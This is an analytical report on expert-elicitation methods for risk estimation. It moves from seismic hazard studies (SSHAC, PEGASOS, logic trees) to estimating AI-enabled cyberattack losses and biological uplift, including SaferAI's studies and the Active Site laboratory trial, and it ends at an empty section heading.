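The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored the seven-member committee. Some of them wanted it to decide which study was right, but it chose to recommend a better procedure for the future. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in such studies are procedural, and that confusion about what experts are supposed to do is a common one. They therefore separated several roles, which Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, describe with the benefit of a decade's experience:

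- A resource expert supplies data or specialist knowledge.
- A proponent expert argues for a particular model, often their own.
- An evaluator expert examines all the models, including those of rivals, and judges how much credence each deserves.
- An integrator makes sure that the evaluators know what they need to know and takes responsibility for the final distribution.
- A peer review panel follows the study and comments on both its science and its procedure.

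The same person can switch between the roles of proponent and evaluator, provided everyone knows which one they are playing. In a study of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the organisers handed out labelled hats to show who was in which role.

The committee also defined four levels of study. A sponsor chooses a level according to how much is at stake and how controversial the science is.

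| Level | Who makes the judgments | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator, usually one analyst | Mainly through published work |
| 2 | An integrator or small team | Individual conversations and occasional meetings |
| 3 | One team that both evaluates and integrates | A series of workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators or teams, whose results a facilitator combines | Workshops and individual interviews |

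All four levels have the same goal. According to the NRC's current guidance for new studies, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), a higher-level study is more likely to have captured the full uncertainty, so it gives a regulator more assurance. The guidance requires independent peer review throughout the study at every level.

Level 3 and 4 studies normally hold three workshops. At the first, participants identify the issues that matter most for the hazard and the relevant data. At the second, proponents present rival models and the evaluators question them. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, and hazard analysts calculate the hazard it implies. At the third workshop, which is for feedback, the evaluators see which of their choices most affect the result and can correct any with unintended consequences, as happened with Livermore's earthquake rates.

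A Level 3 study produced the model that replaced the 1980s descriptions of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. The project ran from April 2008 to December 2011, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. Participants assembled earthquake and geological data going back to 1568. Power Magazine reported that calculations with the new model would probably show a higher chance of any given level of shaking than earlier models had. The same three organisations that had sponsored the committee paid for the work, so this time the regulator and the industry started from one model. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, American plants re-evaluated their hazards using Level 3 studies of earthquake sources and ground motion.

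### From evaluation to a logic tree

Evaluators work in two stages. During evaluation, they collect data, models and methods and test their quality and relevance. During integration, they build a distribution that represents both the best current estimate and the uncertainty around it. The 2018 guidance says this distribution should capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Hanks and colleagues loosely define the center as the median of the credible models, the range as how far these models extend, and the body as the shape of the distribution in between.

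Earlier guidance referred to the views of the "informed technical community", meaning what specialists in general would think if they had seen the same data and taken part in the same debates. An evaluator in a Level 4 study first gave a personal assessment and then estimated how this wider community would see the matter. Budnitz and colleagues wanted experts to agree only that a distribution fairly represents the community's views. They did not seek agreement on a single scientific answer, which they thought almost impossible to achieve. For example, an expert who thinks a rival's model is wrong can still accept that it deserves a weight of 0.2 in the distribution.

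The evaluators record their judgments in a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is an alternative model or parameter value, weighted by how strongly the evaluators believe in it. Suppose they weight two ground-motion models 0.6 and 0.4, and two values for the largest possible earthquake 0.7 and 0.3. The path through the favoured model and the favoured magnitude then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Each of the four paths produces a hazard curve, and the weighted curves give the mean and percentiles.

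A tree covers uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which research could reduce. The random variation from one earthquake to the next stays inside each curve, in terms such as P₁(a). Trees can grow quickly. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies the method to the risk that a power grid's frequency strays too far from its normal value, and its tree has five sets of branches with two or three options each, giving 108 combinations. A model based on the physics of the grid gets a weight of 0.60, and a simpler model, kept as an independent check, gets 0.40.

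In a Level 4 study, the facilitator must decide how much weight to give each evaluator. Equal weights are the goal, but Budnitz and colleagues accept them only if the evaluators have seen the same evidence, are equally credible and together form a fair sample of the field. For an outlier, they ask how many other specialists hold the same view. Under equal weights, a lone dissenter on a panel of five would have a fifth of the weight, but if nobody else in a field of 100 agrees, a weight of 1 in 100 represents the field better. In the earlier example, the lower weight would reduce the mean from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,000.

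This rule is risky for setting a safety margin because the lone dissenter may be right. The committee's definition of an outlier reduces that risk somewhat, since it covers only experts who are far from the rest of the panel and who, in the judgment of the facilitator and the other members, cannot support their position with solid data or reasoning. Under Cooke's scoring, a dissenter would instead gain influence by answering seed questions accurately, whatever colleagues thought.

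### The Swiss study and its critics

The most contested application was PEGASOS, a four-year study of four Swiss nuclear sites, conducted at Level 4 because the regulator required it. Four teams of three experts assessed earthquake sources, five individual experts assessed ground motion, and four more assessed how soil and rock beneath the plants would amplify the shaking.

When the study finished in 2004, its mean hazards were higher than those from studies some 15 years earlier. Klügel, whose 2005 paper the NRC's guidelines cite for the plant owners' view, blamed the SSHAC process for an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". This is a reasonable worry. Suppose a hazard estimate is the product of three independent lognormal factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 at one standard deviation. Its mean is about six times its median, compared with less than twice the median for a single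 such factor. If each panel widens its ranges a little to be safe, the mean hazard rises even though nobody has discovered a new danger.

Musson and colleagues replied in the same year, and the NRC thinks they refuted the criticism. The project's managers made a detailed comparison and attributed most of the increase to faults in the older studies, which had mishandled the random variation in ground motion and contained a calculation error. This answers the charge that the new process had inflated the results, at least for most of the increase, but it does not show that the uncertainty ranges in PEGASOS were the right width. The NRC also has a stake in the dispute because it recommends the SSHAC process to its licensees.

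The Swiss regulator accepted the study, and the plant owners' association started a follow-up project that kept the SSHAC process but added new measurements at the sites. The NRC concludes that the panel on soil and rock had been asked to judge properties that engineers could have measured, and that the money would probably have been better spent measuring them. The owners had also lost touch with the work, partly because the peer reviewers reported to the regulator and not to the project's management.

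### Checking the results

SSHAC studies normally have no equivalent of Cooke's accuracy score. Hanks and colleagues admit that the guidelines offer no metric for judging whether a study has captured the center, body and range, and that 12 years of applications had not produced one. The National Research Council praised the workshops and the separation of roles, but doubted that experts can truly assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue. It also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified.

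The process includes some checks on overconfidence. If an expert's range is much narrower than the spread of estimates from colleagues the expert considers credible, the facilitator should ask why the expert gives almost no chance to the estimates outside that range. The facilitator should also challenge ranges far wider than the spread. These checks may catch individual experts' mistakes, but they will not reveal an error that the whole field shares.

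Another possible check is to repeat a study, as analysts did for the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain. The first study, in 1996, used ten experts, and the second, in 2008, used eight. The second panel started afresh, with data from new boreholes and better methods, and its distribution was very similar to the first panel's. This is encouraging, but six of the eight experts had served on the first panel, and both panels could still be wrong.

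Earthquake estimates have been less stable. An NRC review of eastern plants used a reference value, based on 29 sites, of 1 in 100,000 for the median yearly chance that shaking would exceed a plant's design level. In 2004, preliminary US Geological Survey work suggested that the figure had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. A panel could have captured the change only if its logic tree already gave weight to similar models.

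The most direct test would be to count how often real shaking exceeds the predicted levels, but this takes far too long. Suppose analysts had 30 years of records from each of Livermore's 69 sites, or 2,070 site-years, and treated the sites as independent. If the true chance of exceeding some level of shaking were 1 in 10,000 a year at each site, the chance of seeing no exceedances would be 81 percent. If the true chance were ten times higher, the chance of seeing none would still be 13 percent. A record with no exceedances would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

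*NDSHA* (2017), which promotes a rival method that doesn't use probabilities, argues that this makes probabilistic hazard analysis untestable on any realistic time scale. The objection is strong at the lowest probabilities. But under the older practice of designing for a single large earthquake, engineers called their designs conservative without being able to say how conservative they were. When analysts later calculated the median yearly chance of exceeding the design shaking at existing American plants, the results differed by a factor of nearly 100.

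Analysts can at least test parts of a hazard model against more frequent events, and check whether the whole model conflicts with observed damage. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) applies this idea to the 2020 European hazard and risk models. It argues that the combined models need testing even after their components have passed separate tests. It also describes an earlier proposal to drop some branches of a logic tree and reweight the rest.

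### A logic tree for AI capability growth

Evaluators in the SSHAC process weigh competing models of faults and ground motion that scientists have built from physics and recorded earthquakes. An AI developer has no validated capability model, but could use the process to weigh several weak models.

All the numbers in the following tree are invented for illustration. The tree uses the earlier example of a model that solved 52 of 100 hacking exercises, where the threshold is 60. The evaluators have to judge whether the model will reach the threshold at the next test, after further training.

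| Assumption about growth | Weight | Chance of reaching 60 if the assumption is right | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores keep rising at the recent rate | 0.5 | 15% | 7.5% |
| Progress slows because the remaining exercises are much harder | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| A new training method speeds up progress | 0.2 | 80% | 16.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 23.8% |

Two thirds of the total comes from a branch with a fifth of the weight. Moving 0.1 of weight from this branch to the one for steady growth lowers the total from 24 to 17 percent, and moving 0.1 the other way raises it to 30 percent. The evaluators would learn that they should spend the next workshop on new training methods, and that their disagreement about a slowdown hardly matters. They could not learn this if each expert gave only an overall estimate of 24 percent.

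The tree also has weaknesses that an earthquake study would only partly share. Ground-motion models rest on physical laws and thousands of recordings, while the assumptions in the table are little more than conjectures about a trend. The branches should also cover every serious possibility, but none of the three allows for the chance that the testers' tools are missing much of the model's present ability. Careful weighting cannot fix that omission. The evaluators would need another set of branches for hidden ability, ideally based on measurements with better tools.

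The developer could also apply Livermore's lesson about how to word questions. Asking experts separately for a starting level and a growth rate can produce combinations that none of them believes. It would be safer to ask what score they expect at two future dates, and to show them how earlier models scored.

AI has one clear advantage over seismology because the next test result may arrive within months. If the model does reach 60, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the new training method from 20 to 67 percent and lowers the weight on a slowdown from 30 to about 1 percent. Evaluators could therefore correct their weights repeatedly, but only for test scores. Records of severe harm from AI may build up much more slowly.

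A full study is hard to complete between an AI developer's risk reports. PEGASOS took four years, and even a comparatively quick Level 3 study of ground motion by EPRI took one, while Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months. The 2018 guidance suggests that when new evidence appears, analysts first carry out a small Level 1 study and compare it with the existing one. They then decide whether to keep the old model, revise the affected part or start again. An AI developer could build a detailed tree once and make this shorter check before each new report.

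## Translating AI test scores into cyberattack risk by elicitation

A developer can use a logic tree to estimate how likely the next model is to solve 60 hacking exercises, but not how much damage criminals could do with the model. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate that damage by asking cybersecurity experts. In 2025 it published a small pilot on one step of a cyberattack, followed by a larger study of complete attacks.

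### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a question separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. The organiser repeats this until the answers settle or for a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity helps experts change their minds and makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate.

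The IDEA protocol lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for its four steps:

- Investigate: each expert studies the question and gives a first answer alone.
- Discuss: the group compares answers and reasons.
- Estimate: each expert gives a second answer.
- Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussion as a way to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts don't have to agree at the end.

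In the full protocol, the expert answers each question with the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For example, an expert might put a criminal group's chance of success between 30 and 60 percent, with a best guess of 40 percent, and be 80 percent confident in that range. If the analyst splits the remaining 20 percent evenly above and below the range, 30 and 60 become the 10th and 90th percentiles.

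In Cooke's method, experts give a range for a fixed probability. Under IDEA, they give the range first and then the probability that it contains the true value, an order that is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Unlike Cooke, SaferAI did not score its experts on seed questions, so it had no record of their accuracy to use in weighting them.

### The Cybench pilot

The pilot, published in March 2025, used a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts considered only the malware step. They were told to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the AI model without restrictions. In a separate study, professional forecasters had estimated a 25 percent chance of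 success at this step without AI.

To describe the AI model's ability, the organisers used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises that involve breaking into a specially prepared program or system. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. These times are also a rough guide to difficulty for AI, since models rarely solve an exercise that took humans a long time without also solving quicker ones. The organisers selected five exercises related to malware, with times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve.

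Seven of the 20 invited experts completed the two-hour online workshop, and two of the seven were then excluded for misinterpreting the question. The experts worked in two separate groups. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

The table gives averages of the published final answers. Seven people, including two who left early, answered for the two easiest exercises, and five answered for the others.

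| Hardest exercise the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65 percent. Each expert gave a single number per exercise, so these ranges do not reflect the experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

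### Why the two groups disagreed

For the hardest exercise, the three members of Group A gave 70, 70 and 75 percent, and the two members of Group B each gave 38 percent. The overall average, 58 percent, is far from every expert's estimate.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve difficult problems would help them a great deal. It also thought the hardest exercises came close to real malware development. Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development requires handling many connected problems at once. It added that few people know how to use an AI model effectively for this kind of work.

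The discussions probably widened the gap. One member of Group A raised an estimate for the fourth exercise from 40 to 55 percent after seeing colleagues' first answers of 55 and 60. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard an exercise was to how closely it resembled a real network. But the groups had already differed in their first answers for the second exercise, and with so few people the difference could be chance. Because the members of each group influenced one another, five answers are weaker evidence than five separate interviews would have been.

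This disagreement would matter a great deal to a developer setting a margin. Suppose the developer wants stronger safeguards once the group's chance of success reaches 50 percent. By Group A's estimates, a model reaches that threshold between solving the two-hour exercise and solving the four-hour one. By Group B's estimates, even a model that solves the hardest of the five exercises stays well below it.

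Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't help, because the experts disagree about what solving them means for real attacks. They recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies. They also found that their question lacked detail. The experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

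### From one step to yearly losses

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm from complete attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
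4. Choose test results that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given test result.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The calculation resembles the formula that Anterola and colleagues use, except that it splits the number of attempts in two:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

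A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who redirect invoices to state hackers who steal weapon designs. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and AI models stood in for experts in the other eight. In the scenario the human experts assessed, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. It copies each company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

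The baseline for this scenario is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The figure of 10 groups shows how rough these inputs are. The authors started from about 700 criminal partners of ransomware suppliers and assumed that a third of them, rounded down to 200, were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of these groups attack companies of this size, 40 percent of those both copy and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about nine groups, and their range is 1 to 40.

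The 6.4 percent chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, such as 60 percent for getting in and 65 percent for moving through the network. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. To check the baseline, Murray and colleagues calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms per year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they found plausible. They also secretly changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot errors in the baseline, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates for AI models that don't exist yet.

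The baseline multiplies the most likely values, which understates the expected loss because several factors have long upper tails. For quantities such as the number of groups, the authors use a distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose a and b are simply the published 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes the distributions narrower than they should be. The mean number of groups is then 13.5, the mean number of attempts about 229 and the mean damage about $0.92 million. With the chance of success unchanged and the factors independent, the expected loss is about $180 million, nearly twice the baseline.

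The effects of AI multiply in the same way. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the chance of getting in from 60 to 75 percent, of running malicious code from 50 to 65, of gaining extra privileges from 70 to 80, of moving through the network from 65 to 75 and of encrypting the data from 80 to 90. Together, these moderate increases make a successful attack 2.4 times as likely. If there are also 50 percent more groups, each making 50 percent more attempts, the yearly loss rises 5.4-fold. An expert who leans slightly too high on every question can therefore end up with a very large error, similar to the accumulation of uncertainties that Klügel saw in the Swiss earthquake study.

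Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Many runs produce an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions for the total loss.

### What the nine experts estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, every expert had to judge ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 four-part answers with reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

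The levels of ability came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Neither benchmark fits every factor. For instance, the study used Cybench for the size of the ransom, while noting that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

The experts expected a model that could solve only the easier exercises to give attackers almost no help getting in. Some thought a model that could solve the hardest ones could make success nearly certain, because those exercises consist of exploiting software flaws. They were less sure that AI would create more criminal groups, partly because ransomware suppliers want partners they can trust. The supplier LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts disagreed strongly about ransom negotiations, since a model that is good at hacking may be no better at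 persuasion, and many companies follow a fixed policy on whether to pay.

Overall, the panel expected yearly losses to rise with each level of AI ability. Its distribution for the total loss was so skewed that the mean exceeded three quarters of the simulated values. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Their differences about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the exercise.

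A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability.

Murray and colleagues had no seed questions, so they could not measure calibration. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts, with a mean of 0.38. They suggest that experts with low values may be over- or underconfident. However, this check treats the group's average as the best available answer, and an expert who gives a narrow range far from the average might know more than the others.

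Applying the estimates to a real AI model added another error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, had solved about 20 Cybench exercises. The paper took this to mean that it could solve every exercise that takes humans up to about 45 minutes. But the human panel had judged only five exercises, and the hardest of those below that level took humans 11 minutes. The panel's estimate for "current" AI therefore describes a noticeably weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

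The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Its risk models hold defences constant, assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards, and leave out rare attacks with extreme damage. The first two choices tend to make the estimates too high, and the third makes them too low.

### One large question or many small ones

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a similar structure for a different purpose. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they object that developers' thresholds typically lack a basis in specific threats, and they want to use Bayesian networks to define and monitor better ones. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it.

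SaferAI also writes its models as Bayesian networks, but mainly uses them to estimate losses from test scores. Its simplified networks can't be used to infer, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Jackson and colleagues focus more on combining different kinds of evidence and updating the estimates as new evidence arrives. They illustrate the idea with phishing and do not propose a definite threshold. Both approaches need someone to estimate probabilities for which there is little data.

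Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who commented on SaferAI's pilot before publication, doubts that asking so many small questions improves the answer. He would instead describe a model's abilities to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage they expect per year. Experts could then allow for effects that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, criminals would launch many more of them, but companies would spend more on defence and the easiest targets would run out.

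SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier, and pointed to older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. They conceded that the gain might be lost when the answers are recombined. But estimating each factor separately shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. The researchers also worried that experts answering one broad question would each imagine a different scenario.

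Roger countered that if experts agree on the small questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Using only the organiser's model would hide that disagreement, which is a serious problem because a safety margin should reflect all the important uncertainty. But the pilot's experts interpreted even a narrow question in different ways, so SaferAI's worry about broad questions is reasonable.

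Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts who judge a whole stage of an attack can use what they know about how such attacks usually turn out, including routes that a detailed model omits. Separate answers can also imply a total that none of the experts would believe, as in the Livermore earthquake study.

A cyber panel could guard against this by showing each expert the yearly loss their answers imply and letting them revise. It could also ask half the experts for the total directly. SaferAI would like to compare the two approaches but has not yet had the time or money.

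### Checking the estimates

The best AI models' Cybench scores have risen close to the maximum since the pilot. By the pilot's estimates, a criminal group with full access to such a model should now succeed at the malware step 40 to 65 percent of the time. This is very hard to check, because criminals rarely disclose failed attempts and victims often keep attacks secret.

AI has helped attackers a great deal in known cases. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The extortion case supports Group A's view that AI helps less skilled attackers, and weakens Group B's argument that few people can use it well. But neither case gives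 a success rate, because nobody knows how many others tried the same thing and failed.

Evidence from 2026 is more informative about what AI models can do than about the resulting harm. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This evidence makes Group B's low estimates harder to defend for the strongest models, though it does not show how often criminals would succeed. The pilot assumed full access, so a lack of attacks using a restricted model would not count against its estimates.

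High scores also make Cybench less useful, because a model that can only just solve every exercise would receive the same risk estimate as a much stronger one. SaferAI's method calls for tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so the organisers would need harder tests and a new round of elicitation.

Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to check their predictions. One is to use data from security companies, which observe large numbers of attacks. The paper's ransomware model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for these companies to notice. But AI models and attack patterns are changing quickly, and defences are changing too, so it would be difficult to attribute a rise to a particular level of AI ability.

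The other way is to publish predictions before an uplift study. Suppose half the teams in a study attempt the malware step with AI and half without, and 25 percent of those without it succeed. If 72 percent of the teams with AI succeed, as Group A estimated, a study with about 17 teams on each side would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 38 percent succeed, as Group B estimated, the study would need about 200 teams on each side for the same chance. Detecting a rise to only 30 percent, the low end of the pilot's estimate for the models of early 2025, would take about 1,250 on each side.

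A small study could therefore test Group A's estimate fairly cheaply, if the volunteers and the task were similar enough to real criminals and malware. It could not test how many groups would start attacking or how much damage they would do, the kinds of quantities on which the nine experts differed most.

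## Expert estimates of biological uplift and the trial that tested them

SaferAI's experts may wait years to learn how accurate their cyber estimates were, but experts on biological risk already have an answer to part of their question. In 2025 one panel forecast how AI would change the risk of a deadly epidemic. Later that year a second panel forecast the result of a laboratory trial before the result was known.

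### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

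Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or test result. The institute asked how high the risk would be if tests in early 2026 showed that AI had the ability described in each of 13 scenarios. It also asked about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
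|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their best models private and stop users from getting around the models' refusals, and large economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

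Oddly, a good score on a written test raised the median slightly more than AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. A high score only suggests that AI could help amateurs, while the influenza scenario assumes that it does. The gap is small and may be noise, but many experts may have applied a general sense of "several times riskier" to very different findings.

An analyst can check whether an expert's answers fit together. Suppose an expert gave exactly the median answers, and let q be the expert's probability that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. Then

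0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

where r is the risk if AI falls short. Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20 percent. An expert who thought the result likelier than that would have to raise the first estimate or lower the second.

Most respondents would have passed this check, because they did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute established this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and thought AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. This kind of error is dangerous for a safety margin because a developer who relied on the median date would have expected at least five years to prepare safeguards that were needed almost at once.

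Once o3 had matched the virologists, the panel's conditional forecasts implied a risk of 1.5 percent for 2028. The institute's second panel, which it questioned from August 2025, again gave a median of 0.3 percent, even though its question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel had different members, who may have been less worried. Alternatively, people may revise their estimates less than their conditional forecasts require. That would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to know in advance how much risk a test result implies.

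### A risk with no incident record

As with rare earthquakes, a decade without such an epidemic would be weak evidence about the annual risk. The chance of ten years without one is 97 percent if the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

Experts therefore get no feedback on these estimates, and researchers cannot tell which way of asking gives the best answers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger discusses an earlier project on human extinction by 2100. Domain experts put the chance at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. Karger, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events and that the figures may be too high or too low.

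The median also doesn't show how widely the respondents disagreed. In the second panel, a quarter of them put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. A mean would give far more influence to the people with the highest estimates, as in the Livermore earthquake study. With 77 respondents, a single answer of 20 percent would add 0.26 percentage points to the mean, almost as much as the median itself.

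*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups into parts, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. Its six inputs are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if an epidemic starts. Righetti estimated them from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

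The scenario assumes that AI enables a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Righetti estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis and filled in the same model, their agreement supports the estimate less than independent estimates would.

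The remaining differences between Righetti's estimates and the reviewers' could still change a developer's decision. Righetti estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion, which is the level of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per life, which is well below that level. However, both ranges for yearly deaths span a factor of more than 200.

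Experts on terrorism have faced the same difficulty for decades. Righetti notes that in a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts estimated a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Two analysts of nuclear terrorism later reached very different conclusions from similar models.

### The Active Site trial

Nobody can observe the risk of an epidemic directly, but researchers can measure whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a randomised trial to measure this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

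The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models included o3, and their usual safety filters were off. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

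Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials they needed. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

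Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

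Results for the individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and 18 percent produced the virus, compared with 12 percent. For assembling DNA, the AI group's success rate was 16 percent and the other group's was 18 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, when Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

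### What 77 forecasters expected

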